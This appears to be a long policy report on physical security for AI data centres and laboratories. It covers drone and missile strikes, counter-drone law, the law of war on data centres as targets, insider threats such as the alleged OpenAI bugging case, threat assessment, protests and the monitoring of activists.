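The outages were mostly a temporary inconvenience for many Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine's Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026). But they also affected glucose monitors that people with diabetes rely on. The Digital Economic Security Lab found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains appeared to depend directly on Yandex. This probably understates the exposure, since a clinic may buy software from a supplier that rents its computers from Yandex. Organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova also use Yandex's services, so the strikes could harm people in countries that are not at war.

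### What a private operator can do

Operators first need to detect the threat. In a war zone, the warning will usually come from the state, so the control room needs a reliable link to the official alert system. Elsewhere, a small drone is the more likely threat, and cameras, radar or a guard may spot it. Most of these drones belong to hobbyists, journalists or surveyors. Guards should record the time and the drone's direction, bring people indoors, and call the police. If the drone lands or drops something, they should keep everyone away from it.

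Staff need a separate drill for air raids, because a fire alarm sends everyone out to the car park, which is one of the worst places to be during a raid. The site needs a shelter away from windows, fuel and batteries, with its own air supply and a second exit. Someone on each shift needs the authority to send people there. The site also needs a plan for a fire that starts while the raid continues, such as a second shelter in another building. Keeping fewer people on site during an alert protects more of them than any wall does.

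Hardening means making the building and its equipment more difficult to damage. A stronger roof, screens around cooling equipment and blast-resistant walls around generators can stop fragments and some small drones. Fire walls between halls, sprinklers that release water only where there is a fire, and floors that drain quickly limit fire and water damage after a strike. These measures also help against ordinary fires and storms, which makes them easier to justify.

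Philip Wray, an executive at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that not much can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones. He is right about large weapons, since no ordinary roof would have saved Datagroup's building from a ballistic missile. He may be too pessimistic about smaller ones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that drones knocked several parts of one large Russian campus offline, so apparently not all of it stopped. Separate halls may have helped limit the damage, or the drones may have hit only some of the buildings.

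Spreading work over more sites reduces the capacity lost in a single attack. For example, if a company divides its work equally between three sites and an attack disables two, it loses two thirds of its capacity, whereas with ten sites it would lose a fifth. However, each extra site needs guards, engineers and network links, and each one that holds model weights gives thieves another place to steal them. An AI laboratory might therefore spread its public services widely while keeping encrypted copies of its most sensitive models at two or three distant, well-guarded sites.

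### Who may stop a drone

The operator of a data centre or AI laboratory usually has no right to attack a hostile drone. In the United States, federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and communications law bans private jamming. Equipment that detects drones by intercepting their radio signals may also break wiretapping laws, but ordinary cameras do not raise that problem.

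Until late 2025, only a few federal departments had explicit authority to disable drones. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed that December as part of the annual defence bill, extended that authority to state and local police who complete federal training and use approved equipment, but not to private guards. An operator should therefore find out whether any nearby police force has trained officers and how long they would take to arrive. A drone may be overhead for only a few minutes, so in many rural counties the new law will make little difference during an attack.

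An executive order of June 2025 directed federal agencies to help private owners of critical infrastructure detect drones, and directed the aviation regulator to propose a way to restrict flights over certain fixed sites. Such a restriction would keep law-abiding pilots away, making any remaining drones more suspicious, but it would not stop an attacker.

British law is similar. Jamming is an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and a guard who brings down a drone could face charges for criminal damage or endangering an aircraft. The police can use counter-drone equipment with the proper authorisation. A bill the government introduced in early 2026 would let authorised defence personnel stop drones that threaten military sites, but it does not cover commercial data centres. Since January 2026 many new drones sold in Britain have had to broadcast their identity, which should help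 guards tell a careless hobbyist from someone trying to avoid identification.

In the Gulf states, the armed forces are responsible for air defence, and a company would generally need government permission to have its own jammer. The UAE partly lifted its ban on private drone flights in January 2025, but such rules can change overnight in a war, so data centre operators there need a current contact in the military or interior ministry.

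There are good reasons to ban sites from shooting down or jamming drones. A stray bullet or a falling drone can hit bystanders, and a jammer can interfere with aircraft, ambulances and the site's own radios. The case for loosening the rules is strongest at remote sites with no police nearby, where fewer bystanders are at risk. Even there, a state would have to train and supervise the guards.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

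The law of war divides objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The prevailing view is that an attacker who is in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

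Hosting military work can remove a site's legal protection. If an army runs its intelligence analysis on a few racks, the whole building may become a lawful target, because it is hard to attack the racks alone. The attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Governments and lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm in an attack on a data centre. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that has become a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so on its view an attacker would have to consider damage to a hospital's servers in the same data centre. Both sides would count foreseeable deaths from a failed medical service, but not the inconvenience of a banking app outage.

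Another dispute matters more to AI companies because it concerns sites that no army is using yet. According to the Just Security analysis, a contract between Amazon and a military is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target; the particular site must serve the military or be almost certain to do so. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two law professors at West Point, argues that a contract can be a sufficient sign of future military use, and that exceptionally powerful computers could qualify as targets because of their capabilities. On that view, a large AI campus is at greater risk than an ordinary data centre even before any military uses it.

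The narrower view seems better because nearly every large computer could help an army, so a test based on capability would leave few of them protected. The West Point paper partly guards against this by requiring a definite military advantage, and it warns against presuming that such sites are targets.

| What the site does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the public | Civilian |
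| Stores staff records for civilian officials with no military role | Civilian |
| Trained a model that an army now runs somewhere else | Civilian, unless the army still needs the site |
| Runs a model that analyses intelligence for an army at war | Military objective, if disabling it gives a definite advantage |
| Has a contract for future military work but has not begun it | Disputed |

Backups complicate the second test. The West Point paper argues that destroying one copy of some data may bring too little advantage to justify an attack if the army has others. The Just Security analysis says the advantage is definite but small. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the assessment must ignore backups. Civilian backups may also make an attack easier to justify legally, because the attacker can expect less harm to patients if hospitals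 can switch to another site. These backups are still worth having because they make patients safer.

Commentators disagree about whether Iran's attacks were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. The Just Security analysis says the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites or was almost certain to use them, but that the public facts do not settle whether this was the case. CNN stated that Iran can legitimately claim data centres are military targets, which is too broad because legality depends on what each building was used for.

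Governments also have a duty to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from attack. They could keep military work in separate data centres, as South Korea does with its defence data, or put it in self-contained modules well away from civilian halls. If neither is possible, they could at least keep military work away from health and banking systems. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that such peacetime decisions may determine how much danger civilians face once a war starts. The main objection is that governments use commercial clouds because their own data centres lack the same chips and software.

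An AI company that accepts military work should ask which buildings will run it and specify them in the contract. It should also tell the other tenants as much as secrecy allows. Keeping military work in separate buildings gives those tenants a stronger legal claim to protection, but it does not guarantee their safety, because an enemy may not know about the arrangement or may ignore it. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) raises the same concern about commercial sites that support military AI.

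### The remedies on offer

State air defence is the only remedy that can stop a missile before it lands, but it is expensive and scarce. Russia has too few systems to cover its territory, and Ukraine is short of American Patriot interceptors because the war with Iran has used up the stocks. Nearly 3,000 new data centres were under construction or planned in the United States in late 2025, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), and no government could put a battery beside each of them. The main objection to defending data centres this way is that an interceptor used for one may not be available for a city or a power station. A few sites that run emergency services or national defence might still deserve a battery.

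Deterrence looks like a cheaper way to protect data centres. Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, and to respond to the first such attack with "decisive force". She would leave the list of companies vague. If an enemy ignores the threat, the government must fight over a building or lose credibility. Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck Amazon, so another threat might have changed little. The policy could also encourage enemies to regard company property as part of the American military. Harding's proposal to share intelligence with companies sooner is easier to support, since even a few hours' warning could give people time to leave.

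Dispersal is the defence with the best evidence. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) puts it first among its recommendations, and the experience of Ukraine and of Amazon's customers supports this. Dispersal requires the company to pay for duplicate equipment and staff. The strongest objection is that large training runs are hard to split between distant sites, although backup copies are easy to disperse.

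Underground halls would survive many weapons that could wreck an ordinary building, and some companies already run data centres in old bunkers and mines. Digging new halls for a campus the size of a small town would be very expensive and could add years to the project. The halls would also still need surface equipment to release heat and bring in power and data, and an attack on that equipment could stop the work. Burial makes more sense for a vault of backups, or a small site that must keep running in a war, than for a whole training campus.

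A company can avoid the danger by building elsewhere instead of defending a site within range. The planned Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has explicitly threatened, is reportedly under review. But a company that leaves the Gulf gives up cheap energy, wealthy investors and customers who want their data close by, some of whom cannot legally send it abroad. No region is certain to stay peaceful for the decades a campus may stand. A country out of missile range may also have a government or local workforce more likely to help someone steal an AI laboratory's model weights.

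## Insiders, contractors and visitors

An insider is someone with authorised access who uses it to steal, spy or do damage. Fences, locks and cameras mostly work by separating people who belong on a site from people who don't, so they have little effect on an insider. An insider's badge opens the door without setting off an alarm, and a guard watching the screen sees a colleague at work. Stronger barriers and faster guards can't help until something else exposes the insider. Insiders also have time to learn which alarms the guards ignore and to wait for a quiet night, and they can abandon an attempt without anyone noticing.

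### Who can get in

| Who | Why they have access | Why they are hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | They build, train and run the models | They need secrets for their jobs, so an odd request may be ordinary research |
| Guards | They patrol the site and hold keys | They know the alarms and often work alone at night |
| Cleaners | They enter offices and meeting rooms after hours | They usually work for another firm, and the people change often |
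| Builders | They extend or refit the site | Crews change from day to day, and they work inside walls and ceilings |
| Equipment suppliers | They install and repair chips, cooling and power equipment | Few other people can tell whether their work is normal |
| Other tenants | They rent space in the same building | The AI company chooses neither them nor their visitors |

Job candidates, investors and employees' friends also visit the offices. Most people in the table work for other employers, so a laboratory that checks only its own employees misses most of those who could enter its rooms at night. It has to set requirements for the others in its contracts with the landlord and suppliers.

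### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked for the company as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He is not charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

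The complaint alleges that people often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him close to it almost a dozen times in September, according to the complaint as reported by Tucker (2026) in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about the company's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars.

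After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The camera allegedly filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint says staff also opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and trace it to him. It fired him and said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, but this statement does not cover conversations in the room. Prosecutors have since said that his personal computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, made throughout September, many of them possibly about trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

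OpenAI believes the recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days. If the prosecutors' dates are right, most of the recordings must have come from another device, an earlier visit, or meetings he was allowed to attend. A company that finds a device quickly may still have lost more conversations than that device recorded.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept him in jail because of a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence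 that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that the investigation is not over. On 25 November they asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### Vetting and limits on access

Vetting means checking a person's identity, work history, criminal record and sometimes finances before giving them access. It catches false CVs, relevant convictions and some undisclosed ties, but it misses people with clean records, people who change after they are hired and people who act under threat. In December 2004 a gang held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the officials to help it steal £26.5 million from the bank's Belfast headquarters.

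Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford collected such failures from nuclear sites, armies and other guarded organisations in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). The mistakes they warn against include believing that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations and that background checks will solve the problem. Both beliefs lead managers to relax other controls on trusted staff, who can do the most harm.

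Limiting access often achieves more than vetting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 500 would steal model weights given the chance, and that 1,000 people can reach them. The chance that at least one of those people would steal the weights is about 86%. Vetting that kept out four in five would-be thieves would reduce it to about 33%. Limiting access to 50 people without vetting would reduce it to about 10%, and doing both would reduce it to about 2%.

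The calculation assumes that the 50 are typical of the thousand, but a patient thief would apply for one of those 50 jobs. The people in them therefore need the most careful vetting, repeated every few years. Limits on access do not stop a thief whose job requires the weights. People also collect permissions as they change teams, so someone has to review the list and remove old permissions.

A rule about who may enter a room has little effect if people without permission can still open the door. If the complaint against Alfozan is right, he entered a room he had no authority to use. Badge records can also be wrong about who was in a building. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. According to his indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China.

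### Two people, escorts and searches

Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material, and each person must be able to see and understand what the other is doing. Companies can apply the same rule to computers by requiring a second person to approve any copying of model weights. The rule catches lone thieves and many honest mistakes. The US National Security Agency announced such a rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied a large number of secret files.

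The rule also helps against sabotage. In August 2014 somebody sabotaged the turbine of the Belgian nuclear reactor Doel 4, which stayed shut until December. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. The operator then stopped staff from entering some areas alone.

Two people can still conspire, and Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to rule this out. In 1984, two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, killed her after reportedly arranging to be on duty at the same time. Managers should therefore assign the pairs themselves and change them often. The more common failure is probably that the second person is a friend who looks at a phone instead of watching, or a guard who can't tell a repair from a theft.

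Escorts apply the same idea to visitors, builders and suppliers. A good escort keeps them out of other rooms and notices if they leave something behind. But one escort cannot watch ten builders. For work on sensitive equipment, the escort should be someone who could do a similar job, because a receptionist cannot judge what a cooling engineer is doing inside a machine. Meeting visitors in rooms outside the secure area removes much of the need for escorts. Cleaners can work during the day, while staff are present.

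A search for listening devices combines a physical inspection with equipment that looks for radio signals and hidden electronics. It can miss a device that is not transmitting, and it does not protect against devices brought in later, including phones in people's pockets. Insiders may know the search schedule, so searches should take place at irregular times, as well as after building work and before the most sensitive meetings. Rooms with little furniture and few electronics are quicker to inspect.

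Staff who find a device should tell only the security team, which can call the police and move sensitive meetings elsewhere. If everybody hears about it, the person who planted it will probably not come back, and the company may lose its best chance of identifying them.

### Removed parts, warnings and departures

Hardware fails so often in large AI data centres that parts regularly leave the building. A discarded disk may still hold model weights or a checkpoint. Chips mostly lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, but the boards around them can hold other data. Operators can encrypt every disk, record its serial number, and have two people check that it reaches the shredder. They can tell from the record when a disk is missing, but not whether someone copied it first, and the record doesn't help against copying over a network. New and repaired parts also need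 checks on arrival, because someone may have altered them.

Disposal firms need the same attention. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined a Morgan Stanley business $35 million for failing to protect customers' data. The business had hired a moving company to dispose of old equipment, though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the equipment ended up on an internet auction site with customers' details still on it.

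Colleagues may notice warning signs that cameras can't, such as a sudden interest in other teams' work, unexplained money, or growing anger at the company. Bunn and Sagan found that organisations often assume somebody will report these signs and that managers will understand them. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues had heard him express extreme views, but his superiors gave him good reviews and promoted him. People keep quiet because they don't want to ruin a career or seem prejudiced, or because they think somebody else has already spoken up.

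Staff are more likely to report a worry about a colleague if they can take it to a named person outside their own management, and if the usual response is a conversation or an offer of help. Even a good reporting system will miss a careful spy who gets on well with everyone, and it will attract some mistaken or spiteful reports. An AI laboratory also has to keep this system separate from the one staff use to raise concerns about dangerous models. If the security team treats criticism of the company as a warning sign, employees will stop reporting safety problems.

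When people leave, their badges, keys and accounts should stop working the same day. An engineer got into Cisco's cloud systems in September 2018, about five months after resigning from the network equipment company, deleted 456 virtual machines and shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks. Contractors are easier to forget, because the laboratory may not know that a supplier has dismissed a technician unless the contract requires the supplier to tell it. Removing access cannot recover what someone has already taken, and a former colleague may still get in if an employee holds the door.

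### Whether shared data centres help spies

Colocation centres rent space to many companies at once. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that this lets spies reach servers in person instead of hacking them. An American company's servers may stand one rack away from those of a Chinese tenant that is subject to China's intelligence laws, and short-term contractors often come in to swap equipment. A tenant or technician could plant a device or replace a part. Shah and Feldman say the danger is growing because Chinese and American firms are competing for scarce space in South-East Asia, and landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are.

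Operators can reasonably reply that someone in the same hall cannnecessarily open a neighbour's rack. An operator can put a customer's machines in a locked cage or a separate room, escort everyone who works nearby, and give the customer its own lock, camera and entry records. Buildings with one tenant also have contractors. Shah and Feldman accept that tampering can happen anywhere, and they cite no case of a spy stealing an AI model from a neighbouring rack.

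The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the victim of a successful spy would not know to report it. But the problem seems narrower than the article's title implies. By the article's own figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The largest training runs need whole buildings, so they are unlikely to share a row with other tenants. The risk is more realistic for a finished model that a company copies to rented halls around the world to answer users' questions. Those copies are just as valuable to a thief. Encryption protects them on disk, but the chips ordinarily need the weights unencrypted to run the model.

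Shah and Feldman want companies to know which other tenants share their building, and regulators to set minimum standards for entry, staff screening and hardware checks. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep some model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but they say it is effectively dead. A laboratory can still demand separate servers in its lease. The operator may refuse to name other tenants because it owes them the same confidentiality as the laboratory. In that case, the laboratory can rent a whole room or keep its most valuable models out of the building.

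In a shared office, the landlord's guards and cleaners may have keys to every floor, and a neighbour may be on the other side of a thin wall. Sensitive meetings belong in an inner room that only the laboratory has a key to.

### What the measures cost staff and research

Escorts and second approvals take time. If 300 researchers at a hypothetical company each lost 15 minutes a day waiting for permission, the company would lose 75 hours a day, the work of about nine people. The company would also lose some ideas if researchers couldn't see each other's work, because they would repeat mistakes and miss connections. RAND's higher security levels require many such restrictions, which is a good reason to apply them only to the few rooms and files that matter most.

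Staff who feel watched and distrusted may leave, do the minimum, or stop reporting colleagues to a security team they dislike. Bunn and Sagan list neglecting morale among the worst practices, because disgruntled employees are more likely to become insider threats. Controls cause less resentment when they also apply to executives and when managers explain them. A two-person rule also protects honest staff, who can show that they were not alone with a file that later leaked.

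The worst harm falls on people whom a company suspects because of where they come from. A screening test might flag 80% of would-be thieves and 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, including two would-be thieves, it would flag about 50 innocent people and one or two would-be thieves. If the test relies on nationality, the same groups will make up most of the 50 every time. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended the campaign in 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

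Indira Gandhi's murder makes it hard to argue for ignoring identity altogether. Her killers were Sikh bodyguards, angry that the army had attacked their holiest temple, and she had resisted advice to remove Sikhs from her guard. Removing them all would probably have saved her that day, but it would also have punished many loyal guards. The foreign employees of an AI laboratory share no comparable grievance. A foreign government may well pressure a citizen who has family at home, but it can also bribe American employees.

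Conduct is a fairer and usually more useful basis for suspicion than national origin. According to the complaint against Alfozan, he repeatedly appeared near a room he had no authority to enter and later checked behind its television, which would have been suspicious from anyone. Innocent people also look up meeting rooms and walk past them, so a security team should ask for an explanation before assuming the worst. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, although export controls sometimes require a licence before a foreign employee may see particular technology. A company subject to such a rule should apply it only to that technology and check from time to time whether its investigations fall mainly on one group.

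## Protecting staff and telling threats from protest

An AI laboratory also has to judge whether the strangers who contact it are dangerous. They include customers who want refunds, neighbours of planned data centres, and campaigners who believe AI will kill everyone. Many are angry, but almost none will hurt anybody. Behavioural threat assessment means judging from a person's conduct whether they are moving towards violence. Police forces, schools and large employers use it to find the few dangerous people without treating everyone else as a suspect.

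### What attackers tell other people

Many attackers tell somebody beforehand. *Bombing Alone*, by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014), studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism more or less alone, and found that 64% had told family or friends of their intentions. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018) examined 63 gunmen and found that 56% had revealed their intent to someone. Other people had noticed an average of four or five worrying behaviours per gunman, but someone reported them to the police in only 41% of cases.

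Attackers rarely warn the target. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or approached to attack, prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. A company that monitors only the messages it receives will therefore miss most potential attackers, and also needs reports from their friends and relatives.

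OpenAI went into lockdown in November 2025 in response to alleged threats by a former organiser of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had expelled him after he assaulted a member and renounced non-violence. It also said it had told the police that it feared for the safety of people who develop AI.

These studies all started with attackers and worked backwards. They found that a high share of attackers had talked beforehand, but they don't measure how many people who talk this way go on to attack, which is a tiny share. Investigators also search an attacker's past far more thoroughly than anyone else's, so some of the "worrying behaviours" may be common among people who never hurt anyone.

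### How an assessment works

Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, in *Contemporary Threat Management* (2003), describe a path that runs from a grievance to the idea of violence, then to research, preparation, an approach to the target and the attack. People can stop anywhere along it, and most people with a grievance never get as far as the idea. The assessors try to work out how far someone has gone:

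1. Gather reports in one place. A receptionist may have met a man whose emails customer support has been deleting for months, so both need the same phone number, with someone answering at all hours. Relatives and campaign groups need a way to call too. Staff should write down the exact words, because "he threatened us" could mean almost anything.
2. Look for conduct. Has the person tried to get a weapon, visited the site, asked where somebody lives, or set a deadline? The assessors should look just as hard for signs that the person is safe, such as a steady job or a doctor they trust.
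3. Decide as a group. A security manager, a lawyer and a psychologist who knows about violence will notice different things. If somebody may be in immediate danger, whoever takes the report should call the police first and hold the meeting afterwards.
4. Act in proportion. The company could fix the complaint, ask a relative to help, ban the person from the building, move the threatened employee, or go to the police. A stern letter can make matters worse if the person wants a reaction.
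5. Review the case on a set date, and earlier if something changes, such as a court hearing or the loss of a job. Close the file when the concern has passed.

| What the company learns | What to make of it |
|---|---|
| A man writes that AI companies will kill everyone | An opinion. Open no file |
| A customer sends twenty furious emails about a bill | A complaint. Have a person answer it |
| A stranger posts that somebody should shoot the chief executive | Ugly, but seldom a plan. Look for conduct |
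| A caller asks for an executive's travel dates | Ask why. The caller may be a journalist |
| A man has bought a gun, named a victim and said goodbye to friends | Call the police at once |

Conduct can also mislead. In November 2025, a man jumped on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman. Stop AI said the man was its public defender and was serving a subpoena. Guards had good reason to stop him, but the incident was not evidence that he was violent.

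Anthropic's dealings with the police in 2026 show how hard the later steps are. The company reported threats against its staff to San Francisco police at least nine times, and five of those threats came through its chatbot Claude or its customer support, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In June a man in Oklahoma who could not reach a person about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An employee found that he had a criminal record involving violence and judged the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said the company had been right to report him, though speaking to him about the refund might also have helped.

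Two other reports to the police came late. In July a user wrote that he would attack the headquarters that afternoon, and Anthropic told the police the next day. The offices were closed that week, and the analyst who spoke to officers did not find the threat credible. In August a user wrote on a Friday that he had bought a rifle and was targeting the chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking. It is unclear when anyone at Anthropic first read either message, but if the threats had been real, both reports could have come after the attack.

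### Why most flagged people are harmless

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people write something hostile about an AI company in a year, and two of them will attack it. Suppose also that a program that reads their posts flags 90% of the future attackers and only 1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate. It would flag about 1,000 harmless people and, on average, 1.8 attackers, so a flagged person would have about a one in 560 chance of being an attacker.

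Trained staff now look into each flagged person's conduct. If they clear 98% of the harmless people and keep 90% of the attackers, about 20 harmless people and 1.6 attackers remain, so the chance that a remaining person is an attacker rises to about one in 13. That justifies a conversation or an extra guard, but not treating the person as a criminal. The process still misses about one in five of the attackers who wrote something, and all those who wrote nothing.

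The second stage helps only if it brings in new information. Staff who reread the same angry posts will mostly repeat the program's mistakes.

Screening more people, most of them less hostile, makes it much less likely that a flagged person is an attacker. If the company also ran the program on a million milder critics, one of whom was an attacker, it would add 10,000 harmless people to the list for a 90% chance of flagging the attacker.

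### Offices

Ellis and colleagues reported that in April 2026 a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, spoke of an executive's killing and said he had come to warn someone. A guard cannot tell on the spot whether such a warning is a threat, a delusion or a genuine tip. The best response is to keep the man near the door, away from the lifts, write down what he says and call both the police and the assessors. Gates that admit one person per badge would spare employees from having to challenge strangers, which most people are too polite to do.

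During the November 2025 lockdown, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Its head of security later told them there was no sign of an active threat. Removing badges and logos costs nothing and helps protect staff on the street, where the company can't control who approaches them.

An attacker may threaten both violence and arson, but a lockdown keeps people inside and a fire requires them to leave. Each office therefore needs exits on more than one side and someone on duty who can decide whether to lock down or evacuate. The alert must also reach people who may not see staff messages, such as cleaners, visitors and employees returning from lunch. Only one person should be able to give the all-clear.

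Offices also depend on guards who mostly work for contractors. In September 2026 the guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over stalled pay talks, and Anthropic advised employees to work from home, according to Boguslaw (2026) in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. The president of the guards' union asked who could live on $22 an hour in San Francisco. A company needs a plan for days without guards, and better pay would probably help it keep guards long enough for them to recognise regular visitors.

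### Homes, families and local officials

Executive protection is becoming a standard part of pay packages at technology companies, according to Dunham (2026), in *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. But threats also reach people who have no bodyguard. Ellis and colleagues reported that a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its employees in April. Protection should go to whoever is threatened, whatever their job title, and may last only a few weeks.

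Removing home addresses from public sources is cheap and worth doing before anyone makes a threat. After the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman at her home in June 2025, investigators said the man they arrested had a list of websites that help people find addresses. A company can pay a service to send removal requests to such sites and repeat them every few months, because the entries reappear. Since August 2026, data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website. Property records are harder to clear. Someone buying a house can use a trust to keep their name off the deed, but that does little if people already know they live there. Relatives' entries need to be removed too, since a spouse's entry shows the same address.

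Home security starts with good locks, lighting, cameras and working smoke alarms. A guard can call for help and wake the family, but the guard at Altman's home did not prevent the fire, so the family also needs a room to retreat to and a second way out. Schools should know who may collect the children.

When an employee is threatened, someone else should read and save the hostile messages, so that the employee doesn't have to see them and the police get a complete record. The company can offer a hotel, time off and counselling, and should tell the employee what it has decided and why. Employees who hear nothing tend to assume the worst, or conclude that reporting was pointless.

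Local officials who vote on data centres face similar threats with fewer resources. The city or the police should decide which officials need protection, because a developer that made this choice could appear to be bribing them. The developer can report any threats it sees and help pay for security at public meetings. If it contributes to officials' home security, the money should go through a public fund that covers officials who oppose the project as well as those who support it.

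### Protest and peaceful lawbreaking

On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future", and after two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI, organised the sit-in as part of a campaign in more than 20 states to make politicians break with technology companies. One organiser said her friends had chosen to risk arrest.

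The students broke the law openly, in a lobby, with banners. People planning violence generally avoid attention. A threat assessment team should therefore treat a sit-in as trespass, and investigate further only if someone in the group makes a threat or brings a weapon.

The building's owner may control a shared lobby, so OpenAI and the owner need to agree in advance who can ask people to leave. During a protest, one calm person should talk to the protesters, accept any letter they have brought, and tell them clearly when they must go. Meanwhile guards can close off the lifts, keep the exits clear and send employees through another door. Anyone who calls the police should describe the scene accurately, because officers who expect a violent mob are more likely to hurt someone.

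When protesters occupy a lobby, waiting is often better than calling the police. A few hours of singing does little harm, whereas arrests make the news and may injure people. But waiting could encourage longer occupations, and other tenants have a right to use their building. A reasonable limit is that protesters must not enter working areas or block exits, since even a peaceful blockade could trap people in a fire. In February 2025, protesters locked the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco, and police arrested them.

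Lawful protest requires even less. In July 2026 hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For a march like this, a company needs to know the time and route, tell its staff, and perhaps open a side entrance. A violent person could join a peaceful crowd, so guards should still watch for dangerous behaviour, as they would on any other day.

### The dispute over monitoring

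In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the global threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. On a podcast the year before, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had given his team an hour's warning that a protest would start early. The team used a hotel's service entrance to move an executive out of the way. A colleague said the goal was "proactive and predictive" work on threats.

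Anthropic did not reply to the magazine, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which lets it notice escalation early. Several people involved in incidents it reported to the police were already on its list.

This evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests and keeps files on some individuals, but not that anyone gets a file for peaceful activism. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out that possibility. The word "activism" in the advertisement is a fair reason for suspicion. The hotel story is a weak one, because avoiding a crowd does not harm the people in it.

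Government agencies have issued broader warnings. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. WIRED found that public guides from the department and the FBI do not list "anti-tech violent extremism" as a category.

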